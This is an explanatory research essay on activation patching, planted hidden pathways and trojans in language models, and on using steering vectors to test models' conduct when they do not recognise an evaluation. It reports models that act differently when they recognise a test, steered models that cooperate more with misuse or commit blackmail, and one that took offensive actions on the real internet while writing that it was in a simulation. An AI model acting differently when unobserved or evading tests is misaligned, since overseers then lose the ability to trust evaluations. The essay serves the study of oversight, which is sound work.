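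The researchers expect the illusion to be common in MLP layers. This MLP has 3,072 units but only 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its activation space are disconnected. If two other components communicate through the residual stream, an MLP between them will usually receive the signal too, and some disconnected direction will vary with it. Some other direction will be able to push the output the right way, and DAS can add the two. DAS found an effective direction even after the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, so that direction can't depend on anything the MLP learned.

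The same mechanism can mislead researchers who edit facts. Meng and colleagues' method, ROME, rewrites a fact by making a small change to an MLP's weights. Makelov and colleagues show that in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, ROME is nearly equivalent to intervening on one direction. That intervention almost completely failed without the direction's disconnected part. An edit can therefore succeed in a layer where the model doesn't store the fact.

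### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that such directions reveal how a network distributes information, and that the test that removes the disconnected part is unreliable.

They apply it to the small network above, where h3 is plainly the right answer. Changes that keep 2·h2 + h3 constant don't affect the output, so the direction h3 = (0, 0, 1) has a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8). Removing it leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Exchanging along this remainder moves the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so by this test the genuine direction loses 80 percent of its effect.

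The misleading direction does better, with an output of 2.6. Scaling the remainders back to length one makes both directions give 5. The network has only one output, so every direction leaves the same remainder. The test can't tell a genuine direction from a misleading one in this network, with or without the scaling.

Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from real models. The direction in GPT-2's MLP changed the predicted name in only 4.2 percent of cases, while the model gets about 92 percent of these sentences right. They would read such a low interchange intervention accuracy as a failure to find anything. The measure in the table can look impressive even when behaviour doesn't change. For example, lowering the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as a reduction of about 50 percent. In the experiments on facts, Makelov and colleagues trained a separate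 direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so the direction may only return the source's answer.

The criticism of the fact experiments and the warning about the test both seem right. But the other evidence on GPT-2's MLP doesn't depend on that test. Exchanging the whole activation didn't help, and random weights worked as well as learned ones. Makelov and colleagues also tested the direction on names and sentence patterns that they hadn't used in training. They defend their measure by pointing out that several components usually share one signal, so a component that shifts the preference by half matters even if it can't change the answer alone.

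These experiments can't settle a disagreement about whether the MLP contains two meaningful signals that always cancel. If it does, an exchange would reveal them by changing only one. Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely as a general explanation because it would have to hold for nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components.

### Planting hidden pathways

To find out how well researchers can detect hidden pathways, one needs a network in which their location is known. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, built such networks by adding pathways to four language models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B, which range from 124 million to 7 billion parameters. A planted unit computes

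a = max(0, u · x − b)

where x is the input to an MLP at the last token, u is a chosen direction, and b is slightly higher than the largest value of u · x on any test prompt. The unit is therefore silent on every test prompt, and the model's answers stay the same. An intervention that pushes x unusually far along u switches it on.

The tasks were to choose "is" or "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet", and "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that". Liu and Chen ran 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations, including full patches, mean differences of various strengths and several kinds of DAS. After each one, they switched off the planted units. They labelled an intervention a *wrong-mechanism success* if it had produced the intended answer but the answer flipped back when the units were off.

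They used four kinds of pathway. Silent pathways consist of new units that are otherwise inactive. Hijacking pathways drive one of the model's existing units, and distributed pathways drive 64. In-range pathways drive 128 existing units but keep each one within its natural range, so only the combination of values is unusual.

The obvious way to detect a wrong-mechanism success is to measure how far the patched activation lies from natural ones. Liu and Chen scored each detector by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen genuine one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the pronoun task, the distance to the nearest natural activation scored below chance, between 0.21 and 0.46. The distance from the flat surface that best fits the neighbouring natural activations scored in the same range.

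These scores are below chance, so the wrong-mechanism successes lay closer to the natural activations than the genuine ones did. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change to the activations can change the answer through a planted pathway, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one. Keeping only the splices nearest to the natural distribution could therefore raise the share of misleading ones.

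### Clamping the later layers

Liu and Chen's own test looks at what happens after the patch:

1. Run the model on ordinary prompts. For every MLP unit after the patched layer, record the range that contains 99.8 percent of its values at the last token, separately for each answer.
2. Repeat the intervention, but hold every later unit within the range recorded for the answer that the intervention produced.
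3. Measure how much of that answer's lead over the other answer disappears.

They divide the loss by the typical lead on ordinary prompts:

score = max(0, lead − lead with clamps) / typical lead

A null-space change does not affect any later units, so it scores zero on the clamping test. In a small artificial network, three distance measures set to catch 90 percent of pernicious cases also flagged 93 to 100 percent of harmless null-space changes, while the clamping test flagged none of these changes.

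The next table gives AUROCs among successful interventions, as ranges over the four models and two tasks. For the last column, Liu and Chen first projected each later layer's activations onto a surface fitted to 30 similar natural activations.

| Planted pathway | Nearest natural activation | Clamping | Projection, then clamping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 0.21–0.61 | 0.83–1.00 | 0.82–0.99 |
| Hijacking | 0.25–0.60 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.85–0.95 |
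| Distributed | 0.23–0.62 | 0.82–0.96 | 0.82–0.94 |
| In-range | 0.20–0.54 | 0.39–0.94 | 0.48–0.90 |

The high scores on silent pathways mean little, because Liu and Chen labelled the cases by switching units off, and clamping a silent unit to zero does almost the same thing. Hijacking and distributed pathways are a somewhat fairer test, but they too push individual units out of range. In-range pathways are the hard case, and clamping alone scored at most 0.70 on them in the three larger models. Projection raised this to between 0.73 and 0.85 in both Pythia models and on Qwen's verb task, but on the pronoun task it left GPT-2 at 0.57 and Qwen at 0.48, about chance.

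The test also covers only MLP units at the last token, so it would miss a pathway that runs through attention or an earlier position.

### What DAS does with a hidden pathway

DAS readily used the planted pathways. When Liu and Chen trained it on models with silent, hijacking or distributed pathways, 81 to 100 percent of its successes on the pronoun task got more than half of the answer's lead from those pathways. The share was lower on the verb task, where the model's own signal is stronger: at most 7 percent in GPT-2, 17 to 26 percent in Pythia-1.4B, about 46 percent in Pythia-6.9B and 47 to 76 percent in Qwen. DAS used in-range pathways much less.

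They also ran a restricted DAS search that excluded both the directions that carry most of the natural variation and the direction DAS had found in the unmodified model. If the genuine signal lies in the excluded directions, this search should fail. On the pronoun task, it still succeeded in 8 to 26 percent of cases with these three kinds of pathway, and at least three quarters of those successes worked mostly through planted units.

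High interchange intervention accuracy is therefore not evidence about a model's own mechanism if an easier hidden pathway exists. Liu and Chen deliberately made the planted pathways easy by giving each unit a strong effect on the answer, so the experiment can't show how often such pathways occur in practice.

They applied the clamping test to models without planted pathways and counted the successes that lost more than a typical lead. The share was at most 0.8 percent in GPT-2 and the Pythia models, and zero in Qwen, for full patches, mean differences and ordinary DAS. A mildly restricted search in Pythia-6.9B excluded only the main direction of variation and the direction DAS had already found. It succeeded 2,232 times, and none of these successes failed the test. The genuine signal presumably extends beyond the excluded directions.

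Qwen was the exception. On the verb task, 49 of 154 successes failed the test when the restricted search excluded one main direction, and 47 of 155 failed when it excluded four, or about 30 percent in each case. All of these failures came from patches at the last token in layer 20, where full patches and mean differences produced none. These successes are suspect but not proven false, because nobody knows Qwen's true mechanism. The restricted search is also an unusual experiment, designed to provoke false successes.

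The 0.8 percent figure is reassuring only about pathways that push single units out of range. In models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80 to 94 percent of the wrong-mechanism successes that used such pathways, but at most 2.6 percent of those that used in-range pathways. The figure also can't settle the dispute about MLP layers, because Liu and Chen intervened in the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching there because every update at a token position passes through it and no earlier component can bypass the patch.

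### Interactions and self-repair

A splice can mislead even without a hidden pathway, because a component's effect may depend on the text that the rest of the network is processing. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measure this with four runs. Let Y(i, j) be the output when one component has its activation from text i and the rest of the network runs on text j:

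interaction = Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 2) − Y(2, 1) + Y(2, 2)

Y(1, 1) and Y(2, 2) are ordinary runs, while Y(1, 2) and Y(2, 1) are splices. If the component and the rest of the network contribute independently, their effects add up and the interaction is zero.

The interaction can be very large in GPT-2 small. Researchers took the activation of one of the heads that copy the right name in the task with Mary and John, and inserted it into a run on a text with other names. This raised the preference for that name by 2.58. Removing the same activation from the original run lowered the preference by only 0.29. The interaction is the difference between these two effects, −2.28. So the two directions of patching, which Heimersheim and Nanda use to test sufficiency and necessity, can give very different estimates of a component's importance.

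Vaidyanathan and colleagues also prove a limit:

|interaction| ≤ (change in the component) × (change in the rest) × (maximum curvature)

The changes are distances between activations in the two runs, and the curvature describes how nonlinear the later computation is. For six heads in GPT-2 small, the interaction grew almost in proportion to how far the researchers moved each head's activation from its original value.

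Choosing similar texts therefore helps. When the two texts differed only in a singular or plural word, the rankings of GPT-2's heads from the two directions of patching had a correlation of 0.996. In the task with Mary and John, the correlation was 0.919 when the researchers swapped the names and 0.509 when they replaced all the names with unrelated ones. With unrelated names in GPT-2 medium, it was 0.15. But similar texts also hide the role of some heads. Swapping the names leaves one name repeated in both texts, so a patch can't reveal the heads that detect repetition. One such head ranked second with unrelated names but fell out of the top 26 with swapped names.

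An interaction shows only that the result of a patch holds for a particular pair of texts and may not carry over to others. Any non-linear network has interactions, so finding one is not a sign that the network has left its natural distribution.

A related complication is *self-repair*, in which later components compensate for an earlier change. It explains why disabling GPT-2's main name-copying heads had so little effect, and Othello-GPT's tendency to undo edits to its board has a similar result. After Vaidyanathan and colleagues disabled those heads, another head's contribution to the right name rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and a third head's went from −0.36, which counted against the right name, to 0.24. Disabling all 144 heads lowered the preference for the right name by 3.68, less than the 4.75 from disabling only the 26 heads known to take part in the task. With those 26 heads disabled,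 the others pushed towards the wrong name.

Self-repair can therefore hide a successful exchange, and it can also make a component that does little in ordinary runs look useful. Clamping is also an intervention and may trigger self-repair too, so Liu and Chen warn that their test can overestimate how much an answer depends on unnatural activity, especially in the suspicious cases from Qwen.

### Exchanges that should change nothing

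Most of the experiments so far use splices that should change the model's answer. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* instead tests splices that should leave the model's behaviour intact. A hypothesis about a network implies that some differences between activations don't matter. The experimenter replaces those activations with ones from other inputs that the hypothesis treats as equivalent, and checks whether the model performs as well as before.

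In the addition example, the hypothesis is that location L stores x + y. For the input (1, 2, 3), the activation at L can be replaced with the one from (2, 1, 8), because the first two numbers also sum to 3. The output should stay at 6. If it changes, either L contains something else that affects the output, or the new combination has disturbed the network. Redwood Research used the method on a small language model that continues repeated sequences and on a network that checks whether parentheses match.

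An accidental pathway is less likely to pass this test, because it would have to preserve the right answer over many random replacements. But a vague hypothesis can pass easily because it permits few replacements. For example, a hypothesis that every detail of every activation matters would pass without explaining anything.

Liu and Chen describe causal scrubbing as a way to keep a test on the natural distribution, while Grant and colleagues list it among the methods that deliberately create unnatural states. Both descriptions are fair because each inserted activation comes from a real input, but a run assembled from many inputs can combine activations in a way that no single input would.

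### Remedies and controls

Some remedies change how DAS finds its subspace. Grant and colleagues, for example, penalize the distance between the patched activation and the average of natural activations that have the intended content. In the Alpaca experiment, a small penalty reduced the earth mover's distance without lowering the interchange intervention accuracy. In an artificial task, training on this distance alone cut it from 0.032 to 0.007, and the resulting subspaces worked better on classes held out of training. But Grant and colleagues caution that a smaller distance doesn't rule out a hidden pathway. This caution is more important given Liu and Chen's finding that successes that use the wrong mechanism often lie closer to natural activations.

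Liu and Chen instead penalise unnatural activity in the layers after the patch. They tested this only on GPT-2. On the pronoun task, the share of DAS successes that depended mainly on planted pathways fell from nearly 100 percent to under 5 percent, while the success rate fell only from 94–98 to 87–89 percent. The penalty did not fix the restricted search, which succeeded less often and still depended mainly on planted pathways in at least 92 percent of its successes.

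Other controls apply to a finished intervention, and they detect different faults:

| Control | What it can reveal | What it can miss or get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the disconnected part of the direction and patch again | an effect that relies on differences no later layer reads | can reject a genuine direction |
| Patch the whole component | an effect that disappears when the rest of the component changes too | can hide genuine signals that cancel |
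| Add only the unnatural part of the patched activation to ordinary activations | an effect of the departure itself | unreliable in Liu and Chen's tests, with AUROCs from 0.23 to 0.87 |
| Clamp later units to their natural ranges | units driven out of range | unusual combinations, attention, self-repair |
| Remove the direction from ordinary runs | whether the model needs it without a splice | backups can cover the loss |
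| Patch in both directions | interactions and backups | which other components are involved |
| Use new texts and contexts | overfitting and dormant changes | contexts that nobody tried |

Removal from ordinary runs is one of the most useful of these controls because it tests the natural mechanism directly. Steele and colleagues used it as evidence for their router.

If a text can express the content of a splice, as with the key and the coin, running the model on that text shows which answers to expect and which later units should be active. If the splice gives the same answers with very different activity in the later layers, it probably produces them through a different computation. When no such text exists, as with the impossible Othello boards, the experimenter has to rely on the indirect controls.

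## Testing a model's conduct in a synthesized state

So far, researchers have built internal states mainly to find out how a model stores what it reads. Testers might also use synthesized states to learn what a model would do in circumstances they can't stage convincingly in text. For example, when they test how a model acts unobserved, it may recognise the test and behave better because of it. If testers could set the activations associated with "this is real", their text wouldn't have to be convincing.

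Models recognise some tests. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), the report that accompanied the model, Anthropic looked for *evaluation awareness*, or signs that the model takes a situation to be a test. The researchers ran automated audits, left out those that openly mentioned testing, and examined the model's text and activations. They found evaluation awareness in 7.6 percent of the model's turns and ambiguous signs in another 9.4 percent. In most of the clear cases, the text didn't mention a test. In one audit, the model played a shopping assistant on a darknet market and refused to buy weapons-grade uranium. It wrote about nuclear proliferation, but the output of a tool that translates activations into words referred to a safety evaluation. Evaluation awareness appeared in roughly 0.3 percent of about 2,700 turns from coding sessions inside the company.

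Changing the prompt can sometimes keep a model from recognizing that it is being evaluated, but some circumstances can't be put into a prompt. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* finds that this awareness depends on how plausible the task is rather than on how realistic the scenario looks. Removing metacognitive instructions, which direct a model's attention to its own thinking, eliminated the awareness even in capable models.

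### Inputs that nobody can write

In *adversarial training*, an adversary searches for inputs on which a model behaves unacceptably, and training penalises the model for that behaviour. This fails if the model misbehaves only on inputs that are easy to recognise but hard to produce. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano's example is a model that behaves well until its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a huge number published as a factoring challenge. The adversary can't write that input because nobody has published the factors, but somebody might publish them while the model is in use.

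Evan Hubinger, whom Christiano mentored at OpenAI, developed the idea in a 2019 post, *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*. One of his examples is a model that waits for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. At the time, an adversary couldn't even have shown that such an input was possible.

Christiano proposed that the adversary should only have to describe the dangerous input. He called such a description a *pseudo-input* and set two conditions for any scheme that uses them:

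1. It must remain reasonably easy for a model to behave acceptably on every pseudo-input.
2. If the model behaves unacceptably on some pseudo-input, the adversary must be able to find one easily.

The conditions are in tension because allowing more descriptions helps the adversary and makes the model's task harder. "An input that contains the factors of RSA-2048" is a fair description, but "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone" is unfair because it assumes the failure, so no model could pass.

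Hubinger replaced this restriction with a calculation. For a description α, the penalty is

penalty = P(an input fits α) × P(the model behaves unacceptably, given that the input fits α)

where both probabilities concern inputs during deployment. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the factors turn up, and a 90 percent chance that the model then misbehaves. The penalty is 0.009. If the description assumes the failure, the second probability is 1, but the first is then just the probability that the failure happens in deployment, so an unfair description can't inflate the penalty.

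In Hubinger's scheme, the model is given extra help to make a more capable version, which estimates both probabilities. This version has to be trustworthy and correctly judge how the model would respond to inputs that neither it nor the model can produce.

### Latent adversarial training

If the model's later layers act on an internal signal that the factors are present, an adversary with access to the activations can switch on that signal without knowing the factors or describing the input.

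*Latent adversarial training* uses this kind of access. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split a network into lower layers f and upper layers g. The adversary adds a change δ to the activations between them, choosing it to make the network's error as large as possible. Training then adjusts the weights θ to make that worst-case error small:

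minimise over θ: Σ max over δ of error( g(f(x) + δ), y ), with the length of δ at most ε

Here x is an input and y the right output. Ordinary adversarial training has the same formula, except that it adds δ to x.

Christiano's two conditions also apply to the choice of ε, the limit on how much the adversary can change the activations. Without a limit, the adversary could force any output, and no training would help. If the limit is too tight, the adversary finds no failures. Casper and colleagues also kept each unit's activation within its range on the unaltered inputs in the same batch. This rules out extreme values in single units, but not unnatural combinations of values across units.

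They expect the method to find failures that a search through inputs would miss because it can use states that no real input produces.

To test the method, the researchers planted *trojans*, hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off, and then trained the networks further on clean data that didn't contain the triggers. They planted eight trojans in an image classifier and also tested it against 18 kinds of attack that they hadn't used in training. They measured the trade-off between accuracy on ordinary images and robustness. Latent training improved this trade-off 68 percent more than ordinary adversarial training did, both for the new attacks and for trojans triggered by a small patch in the image. The advantage was only 1.5 percent for trojans triggered by natural objects, and about 1 percent in a classifier that detects descriptions of injuries in text.

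In some configurations, both kinds of adversarial training made a language model more susceptible to its trojan. Training a model against the states an adversary finds therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will behave better in the state its real trigger produces.

### Steering against test awareness

Testers who want to measure a model's conduct rather than change it need a more specific state. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025), Hua and colleagues trained a model to write type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, more often when it recognised a test than in deployment, so they knew how it behaved outside tests. They computed a steering vector from the model as it was before this training. With the vector added, the trained model behaved as it did in deployment, even when the prompt contained a cue that it had learned to associate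 with tests.

The vector's origin in the earlier model matters because a tester usually doesn't know which behaviour a model changes during tests, so a useful vector has to work without examples of that behaviour. But type hints are harmless, and the researchers had introduced the difference themselves. A model that developed such a difference on its own might store it differently.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model trained to output a marker when it recognises a test. Prompts worked better than steering vectors on this model. A sentence saying that the scenario was not an evaluation almost eliminated the marker. Saying that the model was deployed had a much weaker effect, perhaps because someone can also evaluate a deployed model. Steering has an advantage only if the model would not believe such sentences.

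Anthropic uses steering on models when it doesn't know in advance how they will behave outside tests. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it computed three vectors from pairs of similar prompts. One pair contrasted agents that recognise a test with agents that don't, another contrasted monitored with unmonitored output, and the last concerned agents that behave differently when someone is watching. It then suppressed these directions during automated audits.

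The steered model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved somewhat more. The largest increase was in cooperation with users who wanted to misuse it, while the effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation were limited. No transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. The steered model still misbehaved less than unsteered Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Anthropic applied the method to Claude Opus 4.6 in audits, blackmail scenarios, and tests of deception, sycophancy, and biology knowledge. According to a passage quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, the steered model misbehaved more in the audits than Claude Opus 4.5 did without steering, but less than Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Anthropic later repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.7, deception rose more than it had in earlier models.

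Such tests are still needed. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports significant rates of evaluation awareness and says the model does not always verbalize it. Anthropic also found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did.

### When less awareness and more awareness have the same effect

Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, found that whether a model behaves worse when it stops recognising a test depends on the model. They trained probes on passages in which three models reasoned about being tested, and then changed the models' weights slightly along the probes' directions. This changed how often the models' answers showed evaluation awareness, a term they use only as shorthand for what the models' text shows. On one set of prompts,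 the share of QwQ-32B's answers that showed it was 17.7 percent before the intervention, 0.8 percent after suppression and 57.9 percent after amplification.

They then gave the models 150 pairs of harmful tasks, such as forging an academic transcript. One version named a real university and the other an invented one, such as "Test University". The table shows how often the models carried out the task:

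| Model | Test awareness | Real name | Invented name |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | unchanged | 36.2% | 69.7% |
| | suppressed | 28.8% | 53.0% |
| | amplified | 56.3% | 85.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | unchanged | 20.1% | 37.5% |
| | suppressed | 41.8% | 68.0% |
| | amplified | 22.2% | 42.2% |
| Distill-Qwen-32B | unchanged | 12.0% | 20.8% |
| | suppressed | 9.4% | 15.4% |
| | amplified | 27.5% | 40.2% |

Suppressing test awareness made QwQ-32B more cautious, but it doubled Qwen3-32B's compliance on tasks with real names. A model that treats a request as a test may comply because the request seems to have no consequences, or decline because its refusal seems to be graded. The higher compliance with invented names suggests that the apparent lack of consequences influenced all three models.

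The result for Qwen3-32B is harder to explain, because compliance rose after both suppression and amplification, though only slightly after amplification. The baseline was the unmodified model rather than a model given a random change of the same size, so part of the effect may have come simply from disturbing the network.

### What a tester has to assume

To infer from such an experiment how a model will act in reality, a tester needs four premises:

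1. The model's conduct depends on its internal state.
2. The synthesized state has the intended content, for example that nobody is testing the model.
3. The synthesized state affects the rest of the network as a naturally formed state with that content would.
4. The result carries over to situations in which nobody intervenes.

The tester needs to know that the model's conduct depends on the part of the internal state that the intervention changes. It is almost trivially true that conduct depends on the state as a whole for a single token, because the network computes its output from its activations. Anthropic examined a case in which Claude Mythos 5 took offensive actions on the real internet during a cybersecurity exercise, while repeatedly writing that it believed it was in a simulation. When the researchers edited the transcript to make it clearer that this was not a simulation, the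 model acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions. Its stated belief therefore seems to have mattered less than a reader of its reasoning would expect.

Over a longer task, each action changes what the model reads next, so the effect of a small change in the activations can grow or disappear. Whatever revealed the test also remains in the prompt, where the model can read it again at every step.

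### Whether the state has the intended content

Researchers usually name a steering vector after the intended difference between the texts they used to compute it, but those texts may also differ in other ways. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) shows that linear probes can distinguish evaluation prompts from deployment prompts in Llama-3.3-70B, but adding a probe's direction to the model's activations may still change other things. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic computed a similar direction to detect evaluation awareness and found that it agreed only weakly with the tool that translates activations into words, so at least one of the two was an unreliable measure.

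Vectors with different names can also have much the same effect. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that in GPT-OSS-20b, steering with features related to sycophancy raised evaluation awareness about as much as steering with features related to scheming. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) tested vectors for five traits. All five, including the one for deference, mainly made the model act more autonomously and defer less to the user. The vectors for persistence and risk calibration changed autonomy by 1.29 standard deviations, but the traits they were named for by only 0.52 and 0.40. The labels weren't entirely wrong, since the autonomy vector led the model to run code, while the tool-use vector mostly led it to search the web.

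The usual control is to steer with vectors unrelated to the topic. Anthropic computed such vectors from pairs of sentences, such as one about a train arriving at a station and one about a train leaving it, and found that they had little effect. The Model Transparency Team at the UK AI Security Institute got a different result when it repeated the method on GLM-5, an open-weight model, in a scenario that tempts the model to commit blackmail. Smith reports in *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests* that a vector computed from sentences about putting a book on the top or bottom shelf changed the rate of blackmail about as much as a vector meant to suppress evaluation awareness. The model typically committed blackmail when steered towards "bottom shelf", but when steered towards "top shelf" it said that it was in an evaluation and committed no blackmail.

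One possible explanation is that activations on ordinary text vary mostly along a limited number of directions, so the difference between two sentences isn't a random direction. A difference that seems to concern only shelves may therefore overlap with one that affects how the model represents its situation. The team still thinks Anthropic's experiments probably reveal real changes in behaviour during tests.

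A single unrelated vector is a poor baseline. A tester could instead compute 19 unrelated vectors of equal strength and rank them with the target vector by effect. If the target vector were no different in kind from the others, it would come first only one time in 20. However, *SteerCheck* (2026) warns that control vectors built the same way but with randomised signs can keep part of the target direction. These controls may then reproduce some of the target's effect and make a genuine effect look unspecific.

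### Whether it acts like a natural state

The best evidence that steering can stand in for text comes from Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether it would make various statements, some of them typical of a psychopath or a narcissist. Before each question, they put up to 128 examples of answers that fitted such a personality, and they also steered the model towards or away from it. They treat the probability of a fitting answer as the model's belief p in the personality. Expressed as log odds, the effects of the prompt and the steering simply add up:

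log( p / (1 − p) ) = a·m + b + γ·N^(1−α)

N is the number of examples, and m is the strength of the steering. The constant b reflects the model's initial inclination, and a, γ and α come from fitting the formula to the data. Each further example adds less than the one before. The formula's predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's probabilities on data left out of the fitting.

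The formula gives the number of examples at which the two kinds of answer become equally likely:

N* = ( −(a·m + b) / γ )^(1/(1−α))

Suppose that b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. Without steering, the model needs 6² = 36 examples. Steering that adds 2 to the log odds reduces this to 4² = 16, and steering that subtracts 2 raises it to 8² = 64. Steering can thus replace a specific number of examples, as one would expect if steering and examples changed the same internal quantity.

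This supports the premise for moderate steering and simple answers. With stronger steering, the regular relation no longer held, and in Phi-4-mini steering had no clear effect. Steering typically worked in only one or a few layers. Bigelow and colleagues also fitted the formula to behaviour averaged over many prompts, and nearly all their tasks had only two possible answers. Mishra and colleagues compared prompts with steering and showed that equal probabilities don't establish equal states.

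If evaluation awareness follows the same rule, a fixed vector will reduce it more on some tests than on others. Suppose steering subtracts 3 from the log odds that the model treats a scenario as a test. The probability falls from 73 to 12 percent for a subtle test with log odds of 1, but only from 99 to 88 percent for an obvious test with log odds of 5. Average awareness could drop a lot while the model could still recognise the most artificial scenarios, which often involve the most serious misconduct.

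A model in a synthesized state can also behave unnaturally if it detects the intervention. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey added vectors for particular concepts to the activations of Claude models and asked whether they noticed an injected thought. The best model identified the concept in about 20 percent of trials under the most favourable settings. In *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025), Fonseca Rivera trained DeepSeek-7B on this task, which raised its detection rate from 1.2 to 95 percent.

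Detection would be a particular problem for tests of evaluation awareness, because a model that detects an injected state has strong evidence that it is being tested. Models can also learn that such interventions exist. When interviewers asked Claude Mythos Preview about its circumstances, it raised the concern that feature steering affects its behaviour. But in the detection experiments, the researchers asked the models directly about injected thoughts, and DeepSeek-7B needed special training to answer reliably. The results show that networks can learn to detect an intervention, but not whether current models do so unprompted during an audit and then change their conduct.

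Even an intervention that the model doesn't detect can produce the conduct through a hidden pathway.

### Whether the result carries over

How far a result carries over depends partly on how common the natural state is. Anthropic's steering aims at an everyday state, in which a model works without signs of a test. Almost all the company's internal coding turns seem to have shown this state. A state that represents having seen the factors of RSA-2048 might never occur. Hubinger's formula accounts for this difference by multiplying the chance of misconduct in a state by the chance that the state occurs.

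Steering may remove a model's impression that it is being tested without making the rest of the scenario typical of deployment. A model in a blackmail scenario, for example, has both a motive and an opportunity, which rarely occur together in ordinary coding sessions.

Abdelnabi and Salem's results also differed between tasks. On their first set of harmful prompts and on an established benchmark, steering changed how much the models reasoned about tests but did not significantly change how often a judge decided they had carried out the request. The large changes appeared only when the models had to call a tool. The judge may have missed partial compliance, or models may treat actions differently from written answers. Either way, a tester can't assume that an effect found on one task will appear on another.

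### False alarms and false reassurance

If any of the premises fails, the experiment can mislead in two ways. A *false alarm* occurs when the model misbehaves in a synthesized state it could never enter naturally, or for a reason that applies only to that state. *False reassurance* occurs when the model behaves well because the synthesized state lacks whatever would trigger the misconduct.

Testing the model that misbehaves only when given the factors of RSA-2048 could easily give false reassurance. If a tester steers it towards believing that it is deployed, it still behaves well, because it reacts to the factors and not to a general sense of being deployed. Switching on a representation of "large prime numbers" might not help either if the model multiplies the numbers to check them. The tester would have to find and switch on the signal that the check produces. Some conduct also requires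 several conditions at once, such as an opportunity, a motive and the absence of a test. Changing only one of them would have no effect, just as patching in only one of two necessary components can have no effect.

For a decision about whether to release a model, false reassurance is the greater danger. Suppose that a tester puts the probability of hidden misconduct at 10 percent before the test, and that steering would expose such misconduct half the time. If the model passes, the probability falls only to about 5 percent:

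(0.10 × 0.50) / (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90) ≈ 0.05

If steering would expose hidden misconduct 95 percent of the time, the probability falls to about 0.6 percent. Both figures assume that a model without hidden misconduct always passes. The strength of a good result therefore depends on how often the method exposes misconduct when it is present. Experiments like that of Hua and colleagues can help estimate this rate, because the researchers know what the model does outside tests. The estimate may be too high, since planted behaviour could be easier to expose than behaviour that arose unintentionally.

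Anthropic's finding that steering had little effect on deception has the same weakness. Claude Mythos Preview may have no hidden tendency to deceive, or the vectors may have left too much evaluation awareness in place. The model's outputs mentioned tests less often under steering, but most of its awareness was unspoken before steering, so a tester would also have to measure how much the unspoken part fell.

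False alarms matter most when someone wants to claim that a particular model is deceptive or to compare two models, since steering might disrupt one model more than the other. They are more acceptable in latent adversarial training. Their main drawback there is that the network uses some of its capacity on states it will never enter, and developers can measure the resulting loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs. False reassurance is harder to measure, because a trojan that the adversary failed to activate doesn't show up in the training results.

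When testers are only looking for leads, a false alarm wastes little more than the time spent following it up. They can search for an ordinary text that produces the same misconduct they found under steering. If they find one, they no longer need to assume anything about synthesized states.
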